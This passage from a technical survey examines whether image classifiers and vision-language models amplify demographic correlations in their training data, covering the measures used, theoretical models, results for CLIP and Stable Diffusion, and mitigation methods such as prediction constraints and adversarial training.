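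For ResNet-18, k peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1. Widening the network also brought k close to 1, and weight decay barely changed it. When training penalized sharp changes in the output as the input varied, k fell below 1 at every setting tested.

The results on people were mixed. Bell and Sagun trained networks to estimate age on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, after equalising the number of pictures and the distribution of ages across racial groups. Joint training widened all but one of the accuracy gaps between faces that annotators had labelled Black and faces from other groups, but narrowed every gap between faces labelled white and the others.

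On Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from around the world, joint training widened the gaps between the poorest quarter of households and each of the other quarters. The gaps between the richest quarter and the two middle ones narrowed slightly. (The mix of objects differed between income groups here, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

Difficulty amplification and correlation amplification are both strongest early in training, which fits a common origin in simplicity bias. But they respond differently to some changes, such as an increase in network width. Very wide networks amplified correlations more than medium-sized ones in Hall and colleagues' experiments, while greater width reduced k. Bell and Sagun's explanation would be weakened if joint training regularly helped the group that a network finds harder.

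### A theory of the gap in errors

Subramonian and colleagues provide a mathematical theory of such gaps. Their model is again ridge regression, this time on two groups that can differ in their features, in how the features determine the answer, and in how noisy the answers are. Some versions first mix the features at random into a chosen number of new ones, which stands in for the size of a network. The measure is almost the same as k, but uses errors and ignores which group does worse:

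ADD = |joint model's error on group 2 − its error on group 1| / |error of group 2's own model − error of group 1's own model|

The abbreviation stands for "amplification of difficulty disparity", and values above 1 count as amplification. Three hypothetical joint models illustrate it:

| Model | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Gap | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | |
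| Joint model A | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Joint model B | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Joint model C | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

Joint model B is better for both groups than the separate models, but it gets the same score as model A, which is worse for both. Model C counts as dampening even though it reverses which group has the larger error.

The theory predicts that joint training can widen the gap even when the groups are equally large and nothing correlates with group membership, as Bell and Sagun had found. As the penalty is reduced, ADD is generally above 1 and rises if there are more parameters than training examples, and is generally below 1 and falls if there are fewer. When the two numbers are close, reducing the penalty first narrows the gap and then widens it, so the gap is smallest at an intermediate penalty.

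In this model, a small penalty has roughly the same effect as long training, so there may be a best time to stop training, and large models should amplify more the longer they train. Simulations with 400 examples agreed closely with the formulas. But in Bell and Sagun's ResNet-18, k peaked early and then declined, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. This result counts against the theory's account of training time, unless some difference between real networks and the model explains it.

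A high ADD can also come from a small denominator. For two equally large groups whose features differ in a particular way, Subramonian and colleagues derive the approximation

ADD ≈ c / |c − 1|

where c is the noise in group 2's answers divided by the noise in group 1's. At c = 5 this is 1.25, and at c = 1.1 it is 11. Yet joint training widens the gap by the same absolute amount in both cases. The ratio is larger at 1.1 only because separate models for two almost equally noisy groups have almost the same error.

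Their test on images used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. A convolutional network classified each digit as below five or not. The researchers assigned the colours at random, independently of the digit, then mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones.

The error gap between colours was much smaller for the network trained on both colours than for the two networks trained on one colour each, so joint training dampened the disparity. The theory predicts this when both groups follow the same rule, because the network also learns to read green digits from the cleaner red examples. The approximation above gives slight amplification at the same noise ratio of five, so whether joint training amplifies or dampens the disparity depends on the assumption about the groups' features. The test supports the theory's account of noisy labels, but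 it doesn't demonstrate amplification in an image classifier.

### From error gaps to correlations

None of these ratios measures co-occurrence, so a k or an ADD of 1.2 doesn't mean that a correlation became 20% stronger. The classifier that amplified the correlation in the 80 painting pictures was equally accurate for women and men. If separate models would have differed at all, its ADD would be zero, which counts as strong dampening.

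The error gap can also widen without any correlation being amplified. On Colored MNIST, colour and label are unrelated, so there is no correlation to strengthen. A network could create one if it mostly misclassified green digits as certain labels, but we can't tell that from a gap in accuracy.

Error rates still limit amplification, so if joint training raises a group's error rate, more amplification is possible. A theory of error gaps would have to treat false positives and false negatives separately to predict whether the additional errors match the stereotype.

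## Does amplification occur in large pretrained vision models?

Many classifiers now start as a network that someone else has trained on a very large collection of images, often from the web (pretraining). A developer then trains the network further on a smaller labelled dataset (fine-tuning). Other systems skip fine-tuning and assign labels from written prompts such as "a photo of a person cooking". In both cases, it is no longer obvious which dataset should supply the baseline for amplification.

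### Inherited bias

The fine-tuning data is still a natural baseline for a fine-tuned classifier. But the classifier may also carry over associations from pretraining, and these can make the correlations in its predictions stronger or weaker than those in the fine-tuning data.

Suppose the rates at which women and men are shown painting differ by 50 percentage points in the fine-tuning images. A classifier pretrained to tell women from men predicts a gap of 70 points, and one pretrained on landscapes predicts a gap of 60. Both amplify the association, by 20 and 10 points respectively. The 10-point difference between the classifiers is inherited from pretraining, because they differed only in their starting networks. If they had predicted gaps of 50 and 40 points instead, the inherited difference would still be 10 points, but neither classifier would have amplified the association.

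Most of the classic experiments can't separate amplification during fine-tuning from bias inherited from pretraining. The VGG16 network that amplified correlations from label to group on COCO had already been trained on ImageNet, and some of the added correlation may have come from that earlier training.

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) compared networks with different pretraining. They first trained a network to classify CelebA faces as men or women, and three control networks to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 pictures to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured the difference in false-positive rate between women and men.

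Starting from the gender network gave a larger difference than starting from the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Inheritance was stronger when the attribute correlated more with gender and when it was harder to learn than gender. The second pattern resembles Hall and colleagues' finding that networks amplify when the group is easier to recognise than the label. Inheritance faded with more fine-tuning data, and the starting point stopped mattering at around 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

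Changing the fine-tuning data could offset the inherited part. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. When Wang and Russakovsky raised that share to 30% in the fine-tuning data only, the difference in false-positive rates fell from 46 points to 27, with no loss of accuracy.

The experiment is good evidence of inheritance, but it doesn't measure amplification. In the example of the 80 painting pictures, one classifier reproduced the association exactly despite a 33-point difference in false-positive rates. Finding out whether inherited bias amplifies would require calculating the directional measure for the same fine-tuned networks.

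Two studies of models trained on images and text together did use that measure. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, hid the gendered words in picture captions and had three families of models fill them in. They counted how often the chosen gender appeared with common nouns such as "car", and compared this with the training data. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as answering questions about pictures and measured amplification again. They found that amplification after fine-tuning was independent of amplification after pretraining.

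In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built question-answering and captioning systems on 29 versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Across 28 combinations of measures and demographic attributes, they found no consistent correlation between bias in each CLIP and bias in the finished system, including amplification. They attribute this to the models' internal representations becoming more alike during fine-tuning, whatever the starting point. This fits the CelebA result, since datasets for captioning and question answering are far larger than 1,024 pictures.

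However, part of the inconsistency may come from how researchers measure the pretrained models. One CLIP model ranked fourth least gender-biased across a whole set of images but was the most biased on the images with guitars.

### Labels from text prompts

CLIP can also classify pictures without fine-tuning. It converts the picture and each candidate label, written as a phrase, into lists of numbers, then picks the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. It was pretrained on pictures with captions from the web, and nobody had checked which pictures showed cooking. OpenAI has not made the original CLIP's training data public, so outsiders can't count how many of the cooks in it were women.

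To test how changing the training data affects CLIP, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained over 150 versions of the model, each on a billion image-text pairs. They trained some on the original data and others on data altered so that perceived gender no longer correlated with occupation. They then used images from three other datasets to compare how strongly each model linked men and women to various occupations. Balancing the data weakened these links, while longer training on the original data strengthened them.

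Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried removing correlations between gender and related items such as computers and briefcases. This strengthened the links, although it should have weakened them further if unlabelled features cause amplification, as in the example of children in kitchens. They think the extra requirements conflicted with the original ones, because no reweighting of the data could satisfy them all, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that unlabelled features cause amplification.

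The order of training mattered less for occupations than one might expect from the CelebA experiment. Using balanced data for the final 10% of training was enough to change a model's general tendency to prefer "man" or "woman". But the links between gender and occupation depended on the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. Brief fine-tuning may therefore leave much of an association in place if it doesn't train the model on the specific label involved.

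These experiments show that associations in the training data influence CLIP's answers, but not whether the answers exaggerate those associations, because the test pictures came from other collections with a different mix of people.

The same limit applies to comparisons of architectures. Mandal and colleagues found that CLIP's occupation predictions were more skewed by gender with transformer image encoders than with convolutional ones. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models and found that the pretraining dataset predicted bias best, while architecture made little difference. However, they tested whether models place social groups closer to pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures, not how models predict occupations, and only 17 of their models had convolutional encoders.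 Neither study used training co-occurrence as a baseline.

### A mismatched baseline in image generation

Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text prompts, was trained on a public dataset called LAION, so researchers can compare its output with its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) made this comparison for 62 occupations in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated 500 pictures per occupation for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". As a baseline, they sampled 500 training pictures per occupation with captions that mentioned the occupation. A classifier then estimated the perceived gender of each person.

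Amplification for an occupation is

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women and 10% of the generated ones are, the score is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations whose majority gender changed, which excludes the most extreme cases of dampening. The average over the rest was 12.57 points.

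But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics had a caption with a gender word, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics.

Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. Removing the captions with gender words leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women are about 10% of the mechanics captioned simply "a mechanic". A generator that reproduces this share when asked for "a mechanic" will show 10% women. If its output is compared with the 20% in all the pictures, it appears to amplify the association by ten percentage points, even though it matches the pictures with that caption.

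Seshadri and colleagues corrected the baseline by dropping captions with gender words and replacing the random sample with the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. Using similar captions also helps with words that have several meanings. Training captions that mention a "president" often refer to the head of a company or club, whereas the generated presidents looked like heads of state. Finally, the researchers removed the mismatch between prompts and captions by using the training captions as prompts.

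| Training captions used for the baseline | Prompts | Mean amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Four standard prompts | 12.57 points |
| Without gender words | Four standard prompts | 8.66 points |
| Most similar to the prompt | Four standard prompts | 6.76 points |
| Most similar, without gender words | Four standard prompts | 4.35 points |
| Random sample | The same captions | 0.68 points |
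| Without gender words | The same captions | 2.05 points |

Applying both corrections removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The 0.68-point figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a caption that says "female mechanic" largely determines the gender in the generated image. The 2.05-point figure is the better estimate for matched text, and it is still significantly different from zero.

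The remaining 4.35 points depend heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For attorneys, "A portrait photo of" produced 9.4% women, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced 65.1%.

People do type short prompts, so they will see pictures more skewed than the training set whatever the reason. This matters for anyone who uses the generator, but it does not mean that the model strengthened an association it had learned. The finding also can't be transferred directly to classifiers. A generator starts each picture from different random noise, so its output is more like a random draw than the result of applying a threshold to a score, which can amplify a correlation even when the scores are right.

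### The same check for a classifier

The corresponding check for a classifier with labelled training data is to confirm that the training and test pictures come from the same distribution, or to take the true rates from the test pictures. This check is much harder for a classifier that uses prompts.

Captions don't reliably describe what pictures show. A picture of a woman cooking may be captioned "Sunday at Grandma's", and people are more likely to mention the cooking if it is surprising. The share of women among pictures captioned "cooking" can therefore differ from their share among pictures that show cooking. To get a usable baseline, annotators would have to label a random sample of the pretraining pictures for activity and perceived gender without seeing the captions.

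The researchers would then need similar pictures that the model had not seen in training, with the same kinds of labels. They would run the classifier on these pictures with several wordings of each prompt and compare its predictions with the true labels. If the rates in the two samples agreed, a stronger association in the predictions than in the true labels would be amplification relative to the pretraining data.

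In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in a LAION dataset. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in pictures whose captions contain the word. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on this dataset associate the word with pictures of women or men. In a linear fit, the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in these associations for one CLIP model, depending on the test pictures. The corresponding figure for Stable Diffusion was about 64%.

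This is strong evidence that the models' associations follow those in the data, but the percentages do not measure amplification. If three occupations have 55%, 60% and 70% women in the data and 60%, 70% and 90% in the output, a straight line explains all of the variation, even though women's lead over men has doubled in each occupation. A straight line would fit equally well if each lead had halved.

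Amplification would show up in the slope of the line. For Stable Diffusion, both quantities are shares of women, so a slope above one would suggest amplification, although the mismatch between captions and prompts makes this less certain. For CLIP, the model's association is a difference in similarity scores, which has no common unit with a share of pictures. Girrbach and colleagues leave open whether the unexplained part comes from amplification or from more complicated patterns in the data.

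### Few direct measurements

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare a vision-language model's predictions with co-occurrence in its own training data. The 2026 study of CLIP on imSitu reported 7.1 points of leakage amplification without further training, but it used imSitu's labels as the baseline. CLIP had not learned from those labels, so the figure isn't evidence that it amplified correlations in its training data.

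Nair and colleagues compared captions from 13 models with the human captions in COCO. They write that the scores of three models, LLaVA, BakLLaVA and Florence, "cannot be termed bias amplification" because those models had not been trained on the COCO captions.

Their results for BLIP do qualify as amplification, at least relative to COCO. On the original pictures, all four measures they applied gave positive scores for gender, from 0.003 on DPA to 0.11 on a version of leakage adapted to captions. For skin tone, the directional measure was slightly negative, while their new measure was clearly positive (0.16). BLIP therefore seems to amplify associations with gender in the captions, but how much depends on the measure, and COCO is only a small part of its training data.

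Other recent work can't show amplification because it doesn't compare models with their training data. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, asked four models to guess the gender of faceless figures at work. The models guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. The share of women among hairdressers in the models' training pictures could be quite different from 92%.

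A prompt can also contain examples, which act as a small extra dataset. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, gave six models up to eight example pictures with text before each question. When one model, MiniCPM, chose between "his" and "her", its error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. The study measures gaps in errors rather than amplification, but it suggests that a test of amplification would also have to hold the examples fixed.

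### Training on labels from earlier models

If people post pictures online with tags that a model produced, a later model may learn from those tags. Taori and Hashimoto worked out when this makes an association grow without limit and when it levels off.

Say that each model exaggerates the association in its training data by at most δ percentage points, and that a share s of the training labels comes from earlier models. Let e be the level at which the exaggeration settles, compared with human labels. The training data then exaggerate the association by s × e, and the next model adds δ:

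e = s × e + δ, so e = δ / (1 − s)

If people label m new pictures in each round and the model labels k, then s approaches k / (m + k), and the limit is

δ × (m + k) / m

The exaggeration can reach twice δ when models label half of the new pictures and five times δ when they label 80%, and it has no limit when there are no new human labels. Taori and Hashimoto proved this bound assuming that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does and that the pictures keep coming from the same distribution.

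In the experiment with dogs, δ was tiny. The share of predicted dogs rose by only 0.3 points when models labelled half of the new pictures, and by 0.8 points when they labelled 80%. On imSitu, δ was far larger because the first model already overpredicted women by about 20 points. The limit is then 100 points when models make 80% of the labels and 40 when they make half. Both exceed the 30 points between the true share of women and 100%. Women's final share was 97% with 80% model-made labels and 95% with half. The additional human labels barely helped because the first model's overprediction already covered about 20 of the 30 available points. Activities with mostly men also shifted towards men.

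The value of δ also depends on whether a model picks its answers at random or always chooses the most likely one. Taori and Hashimoto tested this on text, using a small language model trained partly on its own output. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model picked words at random from the more probable ones, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely sentence.

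When they trained the model five times as long, it nearly memorised its training text, and the search for the most likely sentence ended at 0.8 quotation marks. This agrees with Nakkiran and Bansal's finding that networks that fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce its proportions. The longer training also made the model much worse at predicting new text.

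## Can amplification be removed, and would that make a classifier fair?

Developers can try to remove amplification by changing a classifier's predictions, its internal features or its training images. Each attempt also tests an explanation of amplification, because removing the true cause should reduce it.

### Correcting the predictions afterwards

Zhao and colleagues published a remedy with their 2017 measurements. It leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts the model's answers for all the test pictures at once. The method looks for the set of answers that the model scores highest while keeping men's share of the predicted agents for each verb within 0.05 of their share in the training set. These constraints link all the test pictures, so an exact search would be very slow. The researchers instead used Lagrangian relaxation, which turns each constraint into a penalty and adjusts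 the penalties in rounds.

Take cooking as an example. Men are 33% of the cooks in the training set, so their share in the predictions must be at least 28%. Suppose the model labels 100 test pictures as cooking, 84 with women and 16 with men, which is 12 men too few. The penalty λ starts at zero and grows by the shortfall times a step size of 0.1:

λ = max(0, 0 + 0.1 × (0.28 × 84 − 0.72 × 16)) = 0.1 × 12 = 1.2

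In the next round, the log-score of "cooking, with a man" rises by 0.72 × 1.2 in every picture, and that of "cooking, with a woman" falls by 0.28 × 1.2. Together, these changes multiply the odds of "man" by about 3.3. If the model favoured "woman" for a cook by less than 3.3 to one, its answer changes to "man". If men's share is now 35%, the shortfall is −7 and the penalty drops to 0.5. Zhao and colleagues ran up to 100 such rounds.

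| Test set | Mean amplification | Labels outside the margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, before | 0.042 | 149 of 212 | 24.14% |
| imSitu, after | 0.025 | 102 of 212 | 24.01% |
| COCO, before | 0.040 | 38 of 66 | 45.40% |
| COCO, after | 0.021 | 16 of 66 | 45.38% |

The constraints cut amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. But many labels still violated their constraints. For example, men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. The method worked least well for labels with little gender skew in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the bias for these labels lies in the images themselves, which a uniform adjustment can't correct. This doesn't fully explain the violations, because a large enough penalty would make the model predict that every cook is a man. The step size or the limit of 100 rounds may also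 have contributed.

On COCO, resetting the threshold for "man" worked better, which suggests that much of the 2017 score there came from the gender predictions. A test by Wang and colleagues, who introduced leakage for image classifiers, supports this. When they applied the constraints to a conditional random field trained on COCO, leakage amplification stayed about the same (12.85 points before, 13.15 after). The constraints corrected the gender ratios, but the model's object predictions still revealed people's gender.

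The method also needs a large batch of pictures and a gender prediction for each. It can't help a classifier that predicts only activities.

### Training a network to hide gender

Adversarial training tries to remove gender from a network's internal features. Wang and colleagues added a second network, the critic, which tries to guess a person's gender from those features. The critic learns to reduce its own error, L_c, while the classifier learns to reduce

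L − λ × L_c

where L is the classifier's error on the labels and λ now sets how much weight the critic's error gets. The classifier therefore learns features that help it recognise objects or activities but make the critic's guesses worse.

| Method | COCO, amplification | COCO, F1 | imSitu, amplification | imSitu, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.93 | 53.8 | 20.47 | 40.1 |
| Adversarial training on the image | 8.02 | 52.8 | 15.49 | 36.9 |
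| Adversarial training on the last convolutional layer | 4.57 | 52.5 | 6.63 | 37.9 |
| Black box over each person | 5.29 | 41.8 | 10.08 | 22.8 |
| Balanced data and adversarial training on the last layer | 2.51 | 39.0 | 4.64 | 30.4 |

The method worked best on the last convolutional layer. At that layer, it removed 54% of the leakage amplification on COCO, where F1 fell by 1.2 points, and 68% on imSitu, where F1 fell by 2.3 points. Covering each person with a black box removed less of the amplification and lowered accuracy far more. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to the image itself, the network learned to cover mostly faces, and sometimes clothing or whole people, while leaving objects visible.

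The remaining 4.57 and 6.63 points come entirely from the random errors added to the baseline. An attacker could correctly guess gender from the adversarially trained networks' output 64.9% of the time on COCO and 62.7% on imSitu, compared with 67.7% and 68.3% from the true labels, so the association with gender was weaker in the output than in the true labels. A classifier can therefore work without much of the gender information that normally reaches its output.

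However, the critic and the attacker do nearly the same job, so training against the critic should lower the attacker's score. The experiment doesn't show, for example, how much less often the classifier predicted cooking for women.

Complete removal is unlikely, because gender cues are so widespread. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found them in COCO and another large dataset, OpenImages, in features ranging from a picture's average colour to people's pose and position. They call removing all these cues "largely infeasible", since a classifier may need some of them to recognise objects.

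*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* shows that such cues can replace one another. Its classifier first scores each imSitu picture for everyday concepts, such as "kettle" or "leash", then predicts the activity from those scores. Removing the concepts most linked to gender barely reduced amplification, and the retrained model leaked information about gender through other concepts.

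For one picture of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the model's prediction. The 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest, and without those 307 the model predicted "cooking" instead. Deleting a few obvious cues therefore can't do much to reduce amplification. Adversarial training reduced leakage amplification to between 6.3 and 7.2 points, compared with 8.7 for the most accurate network trained without it. Both results support the idea that unlabelled features contribute to amplification, and suggest that there are many such features.

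### Deleting weak features

Leino and colleagues attributed networks' overprediction of some classes to weakly predictive features, so they tried removing those features. Their method keeps the features that most influence the output and sets the weights of the others to zero. A feature's influence is the average rate at which the output changes with that feature. The method then searches for how many features to keep for and against the class to minimize overprediction without lowering accuracy on the training data.

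For the "attractive" label in CelebA, this reduced the surplus from 7.7 to 0.2 percentage points, a 97% reduction. (The paper's introduction gives 95%, and its results section gives about 98%.) Accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%, so the surplus was not necessary for the network's accuracy.

The method's success is weaker evidence about what causes the surplus. When Leino and colleagues applied the method to artificial data they had designed to show the effect of 1,000 weak features, it reduced the surplus only from 24.1 to 23.6 points. A standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights reduced it to 5.7 points, though accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.4%.

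Another of their methods deletes weak features until equal numbers point to each class, and adjusts the intercept for each deletion. It had no effect on CelebA. As its formula is written, the successful method changes the weights but not the intercept, so it may have worked partly by shifting the cut-off between the classes. It also targets the total number of faces labelled attractive, and it is unknown whether it narrowed any gap between women and men.

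### The same task for every method

These studies used different models and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, tested several remedies under the same conditions. They first used small pictures from ten categories, with five categories 95% in colour during training and the other five 95% in greyscale. Each test picture appeared once in colour and once in greyscale, so an unbiased network would predict each category equally often for the two versions.

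An ordinary network classified 89.0% of the colour pictures correctly, while a network trained only on greyscale pictures got 93.0% of them right.

The most successful remedy uses two output layers, one for colour pictures and one for greyscale, on top of a shared network. Each training picture updates only the output layer that matches its type. At test time, the network adds the scores from both layers. Each layer's scores are skewed towards the categories that were most common in its training pictures, and adding them largely cancels this skew.

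The researchers then repeated the comparison on CelebA, with gender as the group and 34 facial attributes as labels. They used a version of the 2017 measure based on people's labelled gender. For the artificial pictures, "lean" is the average amount by which the larger form's share of a category's predictions exceeds one half. It measures reliance on colour but not amplification, because the test pictures lack the training data's correlation.

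| Method | Artificial pictures, lean | Artificial pictures, accuracy | CelebA, amplification | CelebA, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.074 | 88.5% | 0.010 | 74.7% |
| Repeating rare pictures | 0.066 | 89.1% | −0.061 | 77.6% |
| Adversarial training | 0.101 | 83.8% | 0.019 | 71.9% |
| Corpus-level constraints | 0.054 | 88.6% | | 73.6% |
| Separate output layers | 0.004 | 92.0% | −0.035 | 76.3% |

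The separate layers nearly eliminated the lean. But when the researchers used only the layer that matched a picture's form, the lean was 0.069, about the same as with ordinary training. Both cases used the same internal features, so the difference came from the output layers. A network's features can therefore contain information about a group without making its answers depend on the group.

This may also explain why adversarial training did badly. A network trained only on colour pictures, so that colour could not be correlated with any category, still learned features that let a simple classifier tell colour from greyscale 82% of the time. If such information arises naturally from learning to recognise objects, removing it is likely to damage recognition. Adversarial training blurred the boundaries between categories, and colour and greyscale pictures could still be told apart 78.2% of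 the time.

The earlier success of adversarial training on COCO and imSitu may be consistent with this. Leakage measures how much a network's raw output reveals about the group, while the newer comparison used hard predictions. A less accurate network can make more errors that follow the correlation even if its features reveal less about the group.

The choice of measure may also explain why repeating rare pictures worked so well on CelebA, while balancing COCO and imSitu did not change leakage amplification. The score of −0.061 means that, among faces predicted to have an attribute, the majority gender's share was on average six percentage points lower than in the data. Wang, Qinami and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to make attributes independent of gender, but it is an overcorrection if the goal is for predictions to match the data.

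Repetition works less well when the rare pictures are few and look very different from the common ones. When the second form consisted of small ImageNet pictures instead of greyscale ones, repetition reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6% because the network overfitted the repeated pictures.

Generating new examples may avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues studied software that grades science answers, and had very few high-scoring answers by students still learning English. They used a language model to rewrite other students' good answers in the style of these learners. This reduced the bias against high-scoring learners about as much as adding real answers did. The result supports the idea that scarcity is a cause of amplification, but the study used text, where style is easier to separate from content than in photographs.

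### Do special methods beat careful training?

Newer comparisons cover more methods and datasets, but they measure gaps between groups instead of amplification. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) collects 12 methods and seven datasets in one software framework because incompatible code and inconsistent tests were slowing progress.

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared about a dozen bias-mitigation methods on seven datasets, including CelebA. They tuned the settings of every method and of an ordinary network, and most of the methods did not reliably beat the ordinary network. The choice of training algorithm, learning rate and pretraining clearly affected both accuracy and group gaps, so some published gains may come from comparisons with badly tuned networks.

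The most dependable method was RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness. It randomly distorts the training pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. It made networks more accurate for both groups on all seven datasets. Tan and colleagues describe this as a gain in parity, but their averages show that the accuracy gap between groups widened on five of the seven datasets because the better-off group gained more.

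Methods that penalise group differences directly reduce accuracy more clearly. In a test on recognising wavy hair in CelebA, one of them raised the score for equal predicted rates from 67.2 to 93.1 out of 100, but lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 80.3%. These methods push the predicted rates together even if the true rates differ, so they can remove amplification but also make the correlation weaker in the predictions than in the data.

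Several methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that pairs bird species with backgrounds, but improving both was harder on pictures of people. Tan and colleagues warn that artificial correlations may be easier to remove than real ones. The correlation in the colour and greyscale pictures, on which separate output layers did so well, may also be easier to remove than real ones.

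### What zero amplification leaves in place

Removing amplification only makes the association in the predictions match the one in the data, and a remedy can do that without helping the people the classifier treated badly. In the example of the 80 painting pictures, the amplifying classifier predicted painting for 36 women and four men, and missed six of the ten men who were painting. Suppose a developer adjusts it to predict painting for 24 women and the same four men. The gap is now 50 percentage points, as in the data, so amplification is zero. But the classifier still misses six of the ten men who were painting, and it now misses at least six of the 30 women who were.

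*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down". It argues that methods which enforce equality while maximising accuracy tend to lower performance for the better-off group as well as raise it for the worse-off group. Only raising performance for the worse-off group would require changing answers the classifier is more confident about, which would reduce accuracy more.

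Wang and Russakovsky nevertheless see good reasons to measure amplification. The measure isolates what a model adds to the associations in its data, and a perfectly accurate model scores zero, so in principle developers can improve the score without losing accuracy. It also distinguishes errors that repeat an existing pattern from other errors. They argue that wrongly labelling women as cooking does more harm than making the same mistake about men, because it adds to a history of stereotyping.

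But they stress that the measure assumes that correct labels exist and that predictions should match them. They consider it most suitable when both assumptions hold, as in some attempts to detect automated social media accounts. A detector of this kind might be biased against names from certain regions. They also give two examples in which these assumptions fail.

### Risk scores with little amplification

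The COMPAS tool scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime. Wang and Russakovsky compared two racial groups and varied the threshold score above which a person counted as high-risk. Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but the groups' false-positive rates differed greatly at all realistic thresholds.

A small invented example shows how both can be true:

| Group of 100 people | Rearrested | Classified as high-risk | High-risk but not rearrested | False-positive rate |
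|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Group 2 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 12 of 70 (17%) |

The tool classifies the correct number of people as high-risk in each group, so amplification is zero. Its high-risk classifications are also right 60% of the time in both groups. Yet people who will not be rearrested are more than twice as likely to be classified as high-risk if they are in group 1. Classifying fewer people in group 1 as high-risk would narrow this gap, but would count as dampening under the amplification measure.

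The labels are also a problem because they usually come from arrest records, which reflect whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, a tool that reproduces the arrest rates passes on that bias without amplifying it. Wang and Russakovsky say one could even call such a tool unfair precisely because it doesn't amplify, since matching the records perpetuates past bias. They also point out that a defendant's risk isn't fixed and that help might change it. By contrast, whether someone in a photograph is cooking is usually a settled fact when the photograph is taken.

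### A verdict that depends on the baseline

Some tasks have no correct answer. For example, Wang and Russakovsky used FitBERT, a program that fills in missing words with the language model BERT, to complete sentences about occupations. It chose a pronoun for a given occupation in some sentences and an occupation for a given pronoun in others. They compared its choices with several possible baselines.

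| Baseline | Occupation influences pronoun | Pronoun influences occupation |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally often | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally often | 0.091 ± 0.015 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 | −0.000 ± 0.004 |
| US labour statistics, 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

FitBERT's answers were the same for every baseline that used the same pronouns. Its choice of pronoun amplified the association with occupation compared with equal use, amplified it slightly compared with Wikipedia, and dampened it strongly compared with the labour market. (By the published formula, a perfectly equal baseline with two pronouns would always give zero in this direction, so the first row presumably relies on a modified version.)

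Of these baselines, only Wikipedia was part of BERT's training data, so comparing the program with it comes closest to measuring amplification in the usual sense. Comparisons with the other baselines show, for example, whether the program treats pronouns equally or reflects the current workforce. Which of these matters depends on how people will use the program.

A negative score doesn't mean that the program is free of gender bias. FitBERT favoured "he" overall, and a general preference like this can produce a negative average. For example, if 90% of nurses are women and the program writes "she" for 60% of them, it dampens that correlation by 30 points. If 90% of carpenters are men and it writes "he" for 95% of them, it amplifies that correlation by only five points.

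### Should a classifier predict gender at all?

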